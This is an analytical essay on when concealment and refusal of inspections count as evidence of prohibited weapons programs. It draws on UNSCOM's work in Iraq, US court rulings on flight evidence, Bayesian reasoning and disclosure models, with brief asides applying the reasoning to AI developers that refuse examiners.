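# Concealment and non-cooperation as evidence of prohibited programs

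## What the inference is and where it is used

The consciousness-of-guilt inference is the conclusion that a party did what others suspect it of, based on conduct such as hiding, lying or refusing access. Prosecutors draw it about a defendant who ran from the police. Governments draw it about a state that keeps weapons inspectors out of a building, and they could draw it about a company that trains the most capable AI models and turns examiners away. In arms control the suspicion usually concerns a prohibited program, meaning work that an agreement, a resolution or a law forbids the party to do.

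A standoff in Baghdad in July 1992 is a simple example of the inference. Iraq had lost the Gulf War the year before, and the cease-fire terms required it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles under United Nations supervision. On 5 July, a team led by Major Karen Jansen of the US Army came to search the Agriculture Ministry. Iraqi officials kept the team out and called the attempt "provocative and designed to humiliate the Iraqi government", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN Inspectors in Standoff at Iraq Ministry*. The inspectors parked their jeeps outside and watched the building. The Independent reported during the standoff that they believed it held a "treasure trove" of information on Iraq's long-range missiles.

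The inspectors had suspected the ministry before it refused the search. They worked for UNSCOM, the United Nations Special Commission, which inspected Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and missiles from 1991 to 1998. According to a White House timeline, UNSCOM claimed to have reliable information that the ministry held archives on forbidden work. The refusal seemed to fit this suspicion, since an agriculture ministry ought to have little to lose from a search for missile papers.

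After 17 days the inspectors gave up their watch for fear of violence, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN Inspection Team Withdraws From Standoff in Iraq* (1992). Iraq let a new team in at the end of the month, under threat of military action. That team found no evidence directly relating to weapons of mass destruction, but its leader, Achim Biermann, said someone might have removed relevant material beforehand, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN Inspectors Come Up Empty* (1992). The search therefore did not establish what the ministry had held on 5 July.

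### What inspectors ask for, and how a party withholds it

Inspectors normally start by checking a declaration, the party's own formal account of its sites, materials and activities. *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker, 1996) describes how this worked in Iraq, where Tucker had served as an UNSCOM inspector. UNSCOM sent copies of Iraq's declarations to about 60 UN member states, and some pointed to suspect facilities that Iraq had left out. Teams then visited sites, took samples for laboratory analysis, interviewed staff, photographed equipment, and read and kept documents. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons, did the nuclear part of the work.

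Some visits were unannounced. The team took a roundabout route so that its Iraqi escorts could not guess the target, told the workers to stay until the search was over, and had helicopters watch the perimeter for anything leaving. Tucker calls these challenge inspections, the treaty term for a short-notice inspection of a site that another party to the agreement suspects. The agreed rules gave Iraq no right to refuse one. A later UN Security Council document (2006) describes UNSCOM's rights of access as unprecedented.

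Non-cooperation is any failure to give inspectors what they ask for. Obstruction is the active kind: blocking entry, removing material or records, or deceiving inspectors. Forms of non-cooperation differ as evidence because some have many more innocent explanations than others, and only some point to a particular hidden thing.

A plain refusal is among the least specific kinds of evidence. It shows that the party wants to keep these people out of this place at this time. During the 1992 standoff, Iraq refused the UN team again but offered to admit "impartial" experts, according to an AFP report in The Independent. A government might well make that offer because it objected only to the inspectors, or because it was trying to delay the inspection. Objections that look like stalling can also turn out to conceal nothing. Tucker describes a field near Salman Pak, south of Baghdad, where inspectors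 suspected that biological munitions were buried. Iraqi officials brought in clergymen, who pleaded for two hours that the field was a burial ground. The inspectors dug for several days anyway and found nothing incriminating.

Delaying an inspection undermines its value as evidence, whether or not the inspectors find anything. If they find nothing after a long wait, the inspected party may be innocent or may have used the time to remove evidence. In March 1996 an UNSCOM team waited 18 hours outside Iraq's Ministry of Irrigation. UNSCOM's deputy chairman, Charles Duelfer, conceded afterwards that any incriminating documents, if they had existed, were probably gone. The inspectors found an incinerator burning inside, and Iraq's UN ambassador remarked that every building has some kind of smoke coming out. The Christian Science Monitor's *An Airstrike Is Avoided, But Iraq Conflicts Loom Over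 Future UN Inspections* (1992) reported that Rolf Ekeus, the head of UNSCOM, had made a similar admission in 1992 before his team entered the Agriculture Ministry.

Cleaning a site is more informative. At Iraqi nuclear sites, workers poured concrete over characteristic features and painted floors to defeat sampling. Before the first IAEA team arrived, they razed one test facility and covered the ground with earth. These steps took money and effort, and they countered particular methods of detection. It is hard to think of an ordinary reason to paint a floor just before inspectors sample it. Even so, a cleaned site is better evidence that something was once there than that the work continues elsewhere.

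The destruction of records is harder to interpret. Before UNSCOM's first biological inspection, at Salman Pak in August 1991, Iraqis burned reams of documents, then said that wartime bombing had destroyed everything. Burning papers removes proof of guilt, but also the proof a party would need to show later that it had ended its program.

False statements have the advantage that inspectors can check them. Iraq declared that ten scientists had worked on its biological warfare program. UNSCOM's analysts noticed that the list had senior officials and technical staff but no middle managers, and they eventually counted more than 150 scientists and senior technicians. Such a lie shows roughly which part of the program is missing from the declaration. The party's other statements may still be true. In a 1998 briefing, UNSCOM accused Iraq of moving and planting pieces of destroyed weapons to support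 its story, but also acknowledged that some other Iraqi accounts had proved correct.

Coaching witnesses or withholding them is probably the weakest sign, since most governments and firms prepare their staff before outsiders question them. Iraqi escorts went further. They stopped plant workers from answering and filmed every interview, which discouraged frank answers whether or not the workers had anything to reveal.

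### The four steps, from criminal courts to inspectors

The phrase "consciousness of guilt" comes from the law of evidence. Hutchins and Slesinger used it in the title of a 1929 law review article, and John Henry Wigmore's treatise on evidence stated the rule, which American courts later quoted, that flight, concealment, a false name and similar conduct are evidence of "consciousness of guilt, and thus of guilt itself". The rule draws on the biblical proverb that the wicked flee when no man pursues, which Judge Holmes (1957) still invoked in *Fruent C. Kimes v. United States of America*.

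The most useful analysis of the inference is in *United States of America v. Larry Allen Myers* (1977), a ruling by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, on a Florida bank robbery. The trial judge had told the jurors that they could consider evidence that Myers twice fled from FBI agents as a possible sign of guilt. The appeals court reversed the conviction on other grounds, but it also examined the flight evidence because the question would probably come up again at a new trial. It held that the value of such evidence depends on how confidently one can draw four inferences, each of which has a counterpart for a state that blocks inspectors.

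1. From the defendant's behaviour to flight. For a state, this is the step from an incident at a gate to a refusal by the government. It fails if a guard acted without orders, or if officials were applying a rule that exists for another purpose. Iraq demanded 15 hours' notice of UN helicopter flights so that it could stand down its air defences, which protected the crews and also gave Iraqi officials a clue to the target.
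2. From flight to consciousness of guilt. The officials must have refused because they had something to hide. Wounded pride or anger at the inspectors would produce the same refusal.
3. From consciousness of guilt to consciousness of guilt about the crime charged. What the officials want to hide must be the prohibited program, and not some other secret.
4. From consciousness of guilt about that crime to actual guilt of it. The officials must also be right about their own position. A ministry might believe that one of its missiles exceeds the permitted range of 150 kilometres when a test would show that it does not.

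Critics cited by the Fifth Circuit thought that common experience doesn't support the second and fourth inferences. For states, the third looks even weaker, as the facts of the Myers case show. FBI agents arrested Myers in California about two months after the Florida robbery, and by then he had also robbed a bank in Pennsylvania. The court doubted that he had fled from the agents, because the agent who testified to the flight first said Myers was three feet from his motorcycle and then said fifty. Even if Myers did flee, he might have fled only because of the Pennsylvania robbery, so the court held that his flight could not support an inference about the Florida one.

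A government nearly always has a reason to conceal things even if it has no prohibited program, because it has other secrets to protect. In June 1996 Iraq declared five Republican Guard bases off-limits to UNSCOM, the UN weapons inspectors, on the ground that searches would threaten national security. Such bases hold military secrets whether or not they hold banned missiles, so Iraq could have had reason to refuse in either case. In 2002 and 2003, governments assessing Iraq failed to account properly for these other reasons for concealment.

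The inference can sometimes hold. In the Fifth Circuit's *United States of America v. Charles Hardin Murphy, Jr* (1993), a man suspected of two bank robberies fled during a traffic stop about a month after the second one. FBI agents had already told his mother, sister and brother-in-law that he was a suspect. He had offered a friend $1,000 to rent a house for him in the friend's name, and he had a police scanner in the car. He claimed he fled because he had been injecting heroin. The court was not persuaded, because an officer testified that he had passed a sobriety test and the record contained no evidence of another crime he might have been fleeing.

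Murphy's knowledge of the suspicion and the lack of a rival explanation supported the inference there. A state's knowledge of the suspicion is easy to establish, since inspectors usually name the site and everyone knows which weapons they are looking for. It is much harder to rule out rival explanations for the state's conduct.

Timing is another difficulty. The Fifth Circuit thought that flight is trustworthy evidence, to the extent that it is, because it is impulsive, "like flinching", and that it becomes less so as time passes after the crime. A government's refusal is usually a decision that officials have discussed, often with a prepared justification, so little about it is impulsive. Tucker observed what may be the nearest thing to a flinch in the Iraqi record. Escorts and plant managers who were cordial at declared sites could turn hostile when a team made a surprise visit to an undeclared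 one. That is stronger evidence than a general policy of refusal, although a surprise visit to any sensitive site might provoke the same reaction.

### Why courts are cautious

American judges have long distrusted flight as evidence of guilt. In *Alberty v. United States* (1896), the Supreme Court found it misleading to tell a jury that flight is a silent admission of guilt, since innocent people sometimes run because they fear arrest or do not want to be witnesses.

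Judge Pell (1978), in *United States of America v. Jerome Jackson*, applied the four inferences for the Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court. When drug agents knocked on Jackson's door in Chicago in February, he ran out the back wearing only trousers. He said he was going to walk his dog. The court did not believe him and accepted that he had tried to flee. But the heroin sale in question had taken place three and a half months earlier, and nothing in the record showed that he knew anyone was looking for him over it. The prosecutor had asked the jury why Jackson would run "if he didn't do anything". Pell answered that whether he had done "anything" was beside the point, because flight evidence with no link to the crime charged could serve to punish the "wicked" in general. The court reversed the conviction. The prosecutor's question closely resembles the common remark that a government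 with nothing to hide would open the door, and Pell's answer applies in much the same way to a government with a bad record.

Courts differ over whether judges should give jurors a special instruction on flight or concealment. The committee comment in the Ninth Circuit's *3.18 Flight/Concealment of Identity* (2018) generally recommends against one, because the ordinary instruction on circumstantial evidence is enough and because flight can be consistent with innocence. Massachusetts judges have a model instruction, *Consciousness of Guilt* (2024), in which they tell jurors that an innocent person may have many reasons for such conduct, that innocent people sometimes feel guilty, and that jurors can never convict on this evidence alone.

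The notes to the Massachusetts instruction are more permissive than the Myers ruling in allowing the inference even where the conduct might reflect guilt about an unrelated offence. They leave the jury to decide how much weight to give it. In Myers, the Fifth Circuit held that the judge should not have told jurors they could draw the inference in that situation, because nobody could say whether guilt about the Florida robbery had played any part in the flight. It also warned that flight evidence is unreliable and may prejudice a jury. The Massachusetts approach seems the better model for analysts judging a state, since the possibility that the state is hiding something else weakens the inference but does not always destroy it. Analysts would still count a refusal as evidence, but give it less weight for every other secret that might explain it.

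### Breach and evidence

Whether a refusal breaks a rule is a separate question from whether it shows a hidden program, and the UN Security Council treated the two separately in 1992. The day after Iraq turned Jansen's team away, the Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1992) called the refusal a "material and unacceptable breach" of Resolution 687, the cease-fire resolution that required Iraq to permit immediate inspection of any location UNSCOM chose. The same note demanded entry so that UNSCOM could establish "whether or not" the building held relevant documents or equipment.

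A breach of this kind is easy to prove because it takes only a duty to admit inspectors and a record that they were refused entry. According to the United Nations (1996), the Council adopted a resolution demanding unrestricted access on 12 June 1996, Iraq refused on 13 June, and the Council condemned the failure to comply on 14 June. Proving that a hidden program exists requires all four inferences, or better evidence of another kind.

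The questions of whether a refusal breaks a rule and whether it is evidence of prohibited activity can also have different answers. A company with no legal duty to admit examiners breaks no rule when it turns them away, yet its refusal might still be weak evidence of prohibited activity. A state that must admit inspectors under a resolution violates it by refusing, even if the state is only protecting an ordinary military secret. The breach alone can lead to penalties, as when a court holds missing papers against the party that shredded them, without anyone having shown what the papers contained.

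In a July 1992 letter to congressional leaders, held in the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, President George H. W. Bush repeated the Council's finding of a breach and insisted that Iraq must not be allowed to defy the Council. His argument was about obedience, and it would have been equally sound if the ministry had held nothing related to prohibited programs. When Biermann's team found nothing, Iraq's official press hailed the result as a victory, but the result did not change the fact that Iraq had committed a breach on 5 July.

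## How far a refusal should shift belief

Even when a refusal is evidence of a prohibited program, it may be weak evidence. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, lets an analyst calculate how weak. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, an account of research he took part in as a CIA analyst, used the rule in its odds form:

R = P × L

P is the prior odds that a program exists, before the refusal is considered. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 30% means odds of 3 to 7. L, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the observed conduct if a prohibited program exists, divided by the probability of the same conduct if none does. R is the revised odds. In Zlotnick's example, a foreign power moves troops to a border. If the move is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, L is 2 and the odds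 of war double. If the move is equally likely either way, L is 1 and the odds don't change.

To judge how far a refusal should shift belief, an analyst needs to estimate both how often parties with a prohibited program refuse inspectors and how often parties without one do. The claim that a state with a prohibited program would obviously refuse addresses only the first estimate.

Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) calls evidence diagnostic when it helps to tell one explanation from another. Its chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* compares undiagnostic evidence to a high temperature, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. Jervis's *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) gives an example from Iraq. American analysts took Iraq's use of front companies to buy certain goods as a sign of forbidden programs, but Iraq typically used front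 companies for legitimate imports too.

### A worked example

If inspectors suspect 100 states equally and 30 of them have a prohibited program, the prior probability for each state is 30%. If guilty states refuse inspection 90% of the time, 27 of the 30 will refuse.

How much a refusal means depends partly on baseline secrecy, which is how much a party of a given kind withholds when it has nothing prohibited to hide. If 30 of 100 states have a prohibited program and 90% of those states refuse, there are 27 refusals by guilty states. If baseline secrecy is low and only 10% of the 70 innocent states refuse, they add 7 more. The probability that a refusing state has a program is then 27 out of 34, or about 79%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, because the likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 10%, or 9, which turns odds of 3 to 7 into odds of 27 to 7.

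If baseline secrecy is high and innocent states refuse 60% of the time, 42 innocent states refuse along with the 27 guilty ones. The likelihood ratio drops to 1.5, and a refusal raises the probability of guilt only from 30% to about 39%, even though guilty states refuse as often as before.

Analysts of Iraq seem to have assumed that a state without a prohibited program would almost never refuse to cooperate. According to the political scientist James Wirtz, quoted by Defense Media Network, they thought no rational actor would accept the political damage of obstruction unless it had something to hide.

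People can also shift their beliefs too little. A CIA paper on Bayes' theorem describes University of Michigan experiments in which students became more confident as evidence accumulated, but by less than the theorem justified. Simulations of intelligence analysis had similar results. So where innocent parties seldom refuse, an analyst may well give a refusal too little weight.

Cooperation is also evidence, and when baseline secrecy is high, it is stronger evidence than refusal. In that case, 31 of the 100 states admit inspectors, and only 3 of those are guilty, so admission cuts the probability of a program from 30% to about 10%. Guilty states admit inspectors 10% of the time and innocent states 40%, a likelihood ratio of one quarter. Cooperation therefore divides the odds by four, while a refusal multiplies them by only one and a half. This holds only if the access is real. Guilty states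 that can steer inspectors away from the sensitive building will admit them more than 10% of the time, and cooperation is then weaker evidence of innocence.

### Repeated refusals

A state that refuses once usually refuses again, so multiplying the odds for each refusal would overstate the evidence. With high baseline secrecy, where each refusal would multiply the odds by 1.5, three refusals would bring the probability to about 59% and ten would bring it to 96%.

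The multiplication is valid only if the refusals are independent, meaning that once we know whether the state is guilty, its earlier refusals do not help predict the next one. Refusals by a single government are rarely independent. If one standing policy, such as a rule against foreigners on military bases, causes all three, the second and third were certain once the policy existed. They add no evidence, so the probability stays at about 39%.

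Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. Suppose that five in eight innocent states have some other secret to protect and refuse 90% of the time, just as guilty states do, while the rest refuse 10% of the time. Innocent states as a group then refuse 60% of the time, as before. The first refusal again raises the probability of a program to 39%, but it rules out most of the innocent states that have no secrets. Nearly all the remaining innocent states are as likely as guilty ones to refuse again, so the second and third refusals add very little. After three refusals the probability is about 41%, and further refusals would not raise it above that.

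Zlotnick found the same problem in the analysis of invasions. He pointed out that "no invasion" covers both a big power that leaves its small neighbour alone and one that threatens it with everything short of attack. After weeks of grim warnings and military alerts, only the second is still believable. Troop movements to the border then seem almost as likely under "no invasion" as under "invasion", so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Analysts who look back after an invasion judge those movements to be much stronger evidence than they were at the time. "No prohibited program" is a similarly broad category, since it includes states with every other sort of secret.

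Dependence between reports can be hard to spot. Jervis found that analysts working on Iraq overestimated how many separate human sources they had, because the description of a single source could change from one report to the next. He accepts that several ambiguous reports, each with some chance of being right, make a conclusion more reasonable, provided they aren't versions of the same report.

A later refusal is more informative if its terms differ from those of earlier ones. *Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance?* recounts that in October 1997 Iraq declared it would no longer deal with American members of UNSCOM but would still welcome all inspectors from the IAEA, the nuclear agency. The difference in treatment might mean that Iraq objected to particular people, or that it had something left to hide in the fields UNSCOM covered and nothing in the nuclear one.

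### A record of lying

A party that has lied about a prohibited program before is more likely to have one now, so the record raises the prior. Sometimes the judgment rests almost entirely on that prior. In 1999, after inspectors had left Iraq, the CIA told Congress that it had no direct evidence of rebuilt weapons programs but that Iraq's past behaviour made rebuilding likely. Jervis defends this kind of reasoning up to a point. Before the 2003 war, American intelligence intercepted Iraqi orders to remove all traces of banned weapons from military bases. He argues that analysts would have read the same messages very differently, and with good reason, if they had come from Canada.

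The record also changes the likelihood ratio, usually in the other direction. A government that has habitually obstructed inspectors may continue after its program has ended, because its officials know no other way to treat them or because the truth would expose earlier lies. It is then likely to refuse even without a program.

Suppose a record of lying raises the prior from 30% to 60%. An analyst who still uses a likelihood ratio of 9 will put the probability of a program at 93% after one refusal. But if this government would refuse 95% of the time when guilty and 85% of the time when innocent, the correct probability is about 63%, hardly more than the prior. The analyst's mistake is using the record to raise the prior but not to correct the ratio.

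A proven lie also becomes weaker evidence as it ages, because it shows what a government was hiding when it told the lie. Zlotnick noted that governments reconsider their decisions, so evidence about a policy in January is less informative about the policy in February. His example was the Soviet Union's assurance in the summer of 1962 that its military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Even an analyst who believed it, he wrote, would not have taken it as a promise for all time.

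### When deception becomes an assumption

Analysts who know that a party has lied before can come to believe that it is always deceiving them. Jervis argues that this happened to British and American intelligence on Iraq. The agencies assumed deception and never asked what information might show that weapons were absent rather than hidden. In one memo, the CIA concluded from years of fruitless UNSCOM searches for biological weapons production units that the units were "well hidden". When Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, accepted new inspections in the autumn of 2002, analysts judged that he did so partly because he was confident that he could conceal his programs. They also counted his refusals against him, so almost nothing he did could have counted in his favour.

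Under Bayes' rule, refusal and cooperation cannot both be evidence that a state has a prohibited program. If guilty states refuse inspections more often than innocent ones, they must cooperate less often, because every state does one or the other. Anyone who treats refusal as evidence for a program must therefore treat cooperation as evidence against it. A sceptic could consistently argue that guilty states are skilled deceivers who admit inspectors as often as innocent states do, but then both kinds of state also refuse equally often, and refusal is not evidence of a program.

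A similar limit applies to empty sites. Barring a mistake, inspectors will find no program in an innocent state, and they are no more likely to find nothing in a guilty one. The likelihood ratio of guilt to innocence for an empty site is therefore at most 1, so finding nothing cannot raise the probability that the state has a program. It leaves that probability unchanged if a guilty state would hide its program perfectly, and lowers it otherwise.

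The CIA memo was half right. Suppose that 30 of the 100 states have programs, and that 15 of those programs are hidden well enough to defeat any search. Inspectors search every state and find the other 15. Of the remaining 85 states, 15 have a program, so the probability for each has fallen from 30% to about 18%. Any program that still exists is indeed well hidden, but each of these states is less likely to have one than before the search.

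Heuer warns analysts not to reject the possibility of deception merely because they see no sign of it, since a well-planned deception should leave few signs. But he would keep deception on the list of explanations only until something disproves it or a systematic search turns up nothing. He also tells analysts to ask what they should expect to see or not see if each explanation is true. An analyst can write this down before an inspection begins. The inspection is a test only if some result would lower the estimate. Wirtz said of the Iraq analysts that no one stepped back and said, "we can't disconfirm this anymore".

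The assumption of deception probably contributed more to those analysts' overconfidence than to their wrong conclusion. Jervis believes that sound reasoning would still have led them to conclude that Iraq probably had active weapons programs, but with much less certainty.

### Why the inputs are hard to estimate

The formula's output depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. The table shows the probability that a prohibited program exists after one refusal, assuming guilty parties refuse 90% of the time.

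| Prior probability | Innocent parties refuse 10% of the time | 30% of the time | 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 25% | 14% |
| 30% | 79% | 56% | 39% |
| 50% | 90% | 75% | 60% |

Two competent analysts could defend estimates at opposite corners of this table. Critics of the method complained about this to Zlotnick's group, which replied that analysts who avoid numbers disagree just as much, only less visibly. Stating the prior and the ratio separately at least shows where analysts disagree. Jervis faults the Iraq analysts for not separating inferences based on Iraq's history from information in new reports.

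The prior matters even when the evidence is strong. In a medical example from MIT OpenCourseWare, an eye feature is ten times as common in people with Marfan syndrome, a rare genetic disorder, as in everyone else. But one person in 15,000 has the syndrome, so someone with the feature still has only about a 1 in 1,500 chance of having it. Doctors can estimate such a prior by counting patients. Prohibited weapons programs are few and secret, and no two suspected states are much alike, so an analyst has to estimate the prior from intelligence reports and a general view of the government concerned.

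An analyst's trust in a report depends partly on what the analyst already believes. Zlotnick observed this with the Cuban refugees who claimed in 1962 to have seen missiles near Havana. Anyone who thought the Soviet Union would never do something so foolish found the refugees hard to believe. Past embarrassment also affects analysts' judgment. After the 1991 Gulf War, American agencies discovered that they had badly underestimated Iraq's programs, and Jervis thinks this inclined them to read too much into what they saw later.

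The rate of innocent refusal is probably even harder to estimate. An analyst would need to know how many innocent parties inspectors asked for access and how many of those refused, but proving that a party was innocent often requires the access it denied. Iraq's Agriculture Ministry, for example, can't be counted as either innocent or guilty, because the later search was inconclusive. Past cases give only rough error rates, and there are even fewer cases involving AI developers. Inspectors also tend to request access to sites they already suspect, so the innocent parties they ask may not be representative of innocent parties in general. The analyst must also decide which parties are similar enough to compare. An army's refusal to open a barracks would look far more suspicious when compared with the refusal rate of chemical plants that receive routine visits than with that of other armies.

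## Why silence is sometimes read as the worst case, and when that reading fails

Analysts can rarely count how often innocent parties refuse inspectors, but they can ask when an innocent party would have a reason to refuse. Economists studied a similar question about sellers who know the quality of their products and can prove it. They found conditions under which every seller with something good to show will show it, so buyers are right to assume the worst about one who stays silent. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom reached this result independently and both published it in 1981, Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*.

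### The unraveling argument

Suppose that sellers' products vary evenly in quality from 0 to 1, and that buyers pay for whatever quality they expect. Every seller has a certificate of quality that nobody can forge, and showing it costs nothing. If no seller showed a certificate, buyers would expect average quality and pay 0.5. Every seller above 0.5 would then do better to show the certificate, since a seller of quality 0.9, for example, could charge 0.9. Buyers can follow this reasoning, so they conclude that a silent seller must be below 0.5 and offer only 0.25, the average of those who remain. That gives sellers between 0.25 and 0.5 a reason to show their certificates too. The price offered to silent sellers drops to 0.125 and keeps falling until only the worst sellers have nothing to gain from showing their certificates.

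Economists call this unraveling. In inspections, "quality" corresponds to how reassuring the truth about a state is, and "price" to how well other governments treat it. If the argument held for states, innocent ones would never refuse to cooperate, so a single refusal would prove guilt. But it holds only if the state has proof, observers know it does, showing it has no downside, and the state wants observers to see how reassuring the truth is. These conditions often don't all hold for inspected states.

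### When proof has a price

Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 worked out what happens when disclosure is costly. Take the same even spread of quality, and let proof cost c. A party of quality q that proves it ends up with q − c. A party that stays silent gets the average quality of everyone who stays silent. Parties with the best facts gain most from proof, so there is a cut-off t above which they disclose and below which they do not. The silent parties lie evenly between 0 and t, and their average is t/2. A party exactly at the cut-off must do equally well either way:

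t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

Therefore, 20% of parties stay silent when the cost is 0.1, and 80% do when it is 0.4. At a cost of 0.5, nobody gains from disclosing.

Suppose that only the lowest 10% of parties have a prohibited program. When proof costs 0.1, 20% of parties stay silent, and half of those are guilty. When proof costs 0.4, 80% stay silent, and the guilty are 10 of every 80 silent parties, or 12.5%, hardly more than the prior of 10%. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to about 1.3.

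An observer who underestimates the cost of proof will judge silence too harshly. Suppose proof costs 0.4, but the observer believes it costs 0.1 and so values silence at 0.1. Parties then disclose only if their quality q, minus 0.4, is more than 0.1, so everyone below 0.5 stays silent. The average quality of the silent parties is 0.25, two and a half times the value the observer assigned them.

Inspectors' salaries are trivial beside the cost of weapons or war, so the main drawback for a state of proving its compliance is that it exposes other secrets. How much it exposes depends on how the inspection works, so access methods that protect an AI developer's secrets could make its refusal stronger evidence of a prohibited program.

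### When there may be no proof to show

Unraveling can also fail when providing proof is no burden, if the observer doesn't know whether the party has any proof. Ronald Dye considered this case in 1985, as did Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon in 1988.

Suppose that 100 parties are spread evenly across a quality scale from zero to one, and that 25 of them, also spread evenly, cannot prove their quality. The observer can't tell these 25 from parties that are withholding bad news. In equilibrium, the observer assumes that a silent party has an average quality of one third. Of the 75 parties with proof, the 50 above one third disclose it and the 25 below keep quiet. The silent group therefore contains 25 parties that are hiding bad news, whose average quality is one sixth, and 25 that have no proof to show, whose average is one half. The average of the whole group is one third, which matches the observer's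 assumption.

A state that destroyed its weapons and then its records cannot prove with documents that it disarmed. Inspectors who believe that governments always keep files will interpret the missing records as a refusal to hand them over. A guilty state can exploit the same uncertainty by falsely claiming that its records were destroyed.

The comparison with a government that burned its files is imperfect, because parties in the model lack proof by bad luck, whereas the government chose to destroy its records. If governments with incriminating files are more likely to burn them, the observer should value silence below one third. A state without records can still open its buildings, so missing records explain a failure to produce documents better than they explain refusing access.

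### When an unarmed state gains from doubt

Sellers all want buyers to think well of their goods, but a weak state may not want a rival to learn that it is harmless. Baliga and Sjöström (2008) built a model around this difference in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*.

The players are a big power, which everyone knows is armed, and a small power that starts without advanced weapons. The small power first decides whether to fund a weapons program, which may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes and cost it very little. Finally, the big power decides whether to attack. The table gives the payoffs before subtracting the costs of the program and the inspection, with the big power's payoff first in each cell.

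| | Small power is armed | Small power is unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Big power attacks | a − w, g − h | a, −h |
| Big power holds back | −d, b | 0, 0 |

Here a is the big power's gain from attacking, w is the damage the weapons do to it, and d is the danger of leaving an armed state alone. The small power loses h if attacked, recovers g if it can fight back with its weapons, and gets b from having them in peacetime. Only the big power knows a. A dove has a negative a and does not want to attack an unarmed state. A hawk would attack even a state it knew to be armed. An opportunist would attack an unarmed state but is normally deterred by an armed one. There is a small chance that the small power's ruler is "crazy", meaning likely to do something like share the weapons with terrorists. In that case d is so large that even an opportunist would attack to remove the weapons.

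The model always has an equilibrium in which the small power's status becomes known. In the version Baliga and Sjöström use for their proof, the small power always tries to arm and admits inspectors only if it succeeds. A refusal then shows that it has no weapons, and opportunists attack. This is the opposite of the usual inference about weapons, although the small power did have a program.

Another equilibrium always exists in which the small power never admits inspectors, so a refusal gives the big power no information. An unarmed state refuses because proof of weakness would invite attack. If the state is armed, it refuses because the big power would take a display of weapons as a sign of a crazy ruler, who has more to gain from displaying them.

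Doubt about whether a small power is armed can then deter attack in place of weapons. Suppose that a weapons program costs 2 and succeeds half the time, and that the weapons would save the small power 10 in a war. The program is worth its cost only if the chance of attack is above 40%. If opportunists and hawks together make up 70% of possible big powers, a small power known to be unarmed faces a 70% chance of attack and will try to arm. If doubt holds the chance down to 40%, a normal ruler may not bother to arm.

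Baliga and Sjöström conclude that when weapons are fairly expensive, every type of big power does better without inspections, because fewer small powers arm. When weapons are cheap, opportunists prefer inspections, because doubt doesn't prevent enough arming to make up for their mistakes. The small power takes a risk either way, because an opportunist in doubt sometimes attacks a state that is armed. If weapons cost so much that even a state known to be unarmed would not build them, the big power gains nothing from ambiguity.

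The result depends heavily on the crazy ruler. If the big power feared such a ruler's weapons less, displaying weapons would always deter it, and the unraveling argument would apply again. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a state with two adversaries, one inclined to attack if the state is weak and the other inclined to attack pre-emptively if it is developing strong forces. Whether the state stays ambiguous depends on how hawkish the adversaries are and how good their intelligence is. This model seems closer to the position of a state with a hostile neighbour and a distant superpower, though it is disputed whether Saddam Hussein refused inspections for such a reason.

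### When an inspection reveals too much

An innocent state may also refuse monitoring in order to protect its other secrets. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models two states that bargain repeatedly over a disputed good. In each period, one state either offers a division of the good or takes a costly action such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The other state chooses whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept the offer, and may then pay to arm in secret, with some chance of success. If it succeeds, it can demand a bigger share.

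Monitoring makes secret arming easier to catch, but it also improves the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict, because inspectors may find targets or recruit spies. So a deal with inspections must allow enough access to deter cheating without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. If inspectors need a 70% chance of catching a secret program, but any access that gives them more than a 50% chance would make an attack attractive, no level of access works. Without this trade-off between transparency and security, the two states can always reach a deal, however tempting it is to cheat.

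Coe and Vaynman's best example of a refusal that hid weakness comes from Britain between the world wars. British leaders opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because the country's stocks of war material had run so low. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned of the shortage, it might have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. A foreign observer who took British reluctance as a sign of secret rearmament would have concluded the opposite of the truth.

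The talks that led to the 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles show that well-designed inspections can ease the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept those terms either. A later American plan gave inspectors access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Both governments then judged the risk acceptable. The Soviet refusal of the first plan was weak evidence of an intention to cheat, since the Americans later rejected the same terms.

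Coe and Vaynman's model does not fully explain an innocent refusal. It shows why a state would make sacrifices to keep inspectors out even if it had no weapons to hide, but when the states in the model fail to reach a deal, the closed state also tries to arm. A reader who took that equilibrium literally would infer a program from a refusal made without a deal. Yet by Coe and Vaynman's own account, Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 and went on obstructing inspectors.

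The trade-off is more severe for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 technologies that have both military and civilian uses. In its account, which is not a formal game, governments weigh the savings and safety of an arms limit against the cost of checking it and the secrets that checking would expose. Two properties of a technology matter most. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. Inspectors need closer access when it is low. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. When integration is high, inspectors see more that has nothing to do with the agreement.

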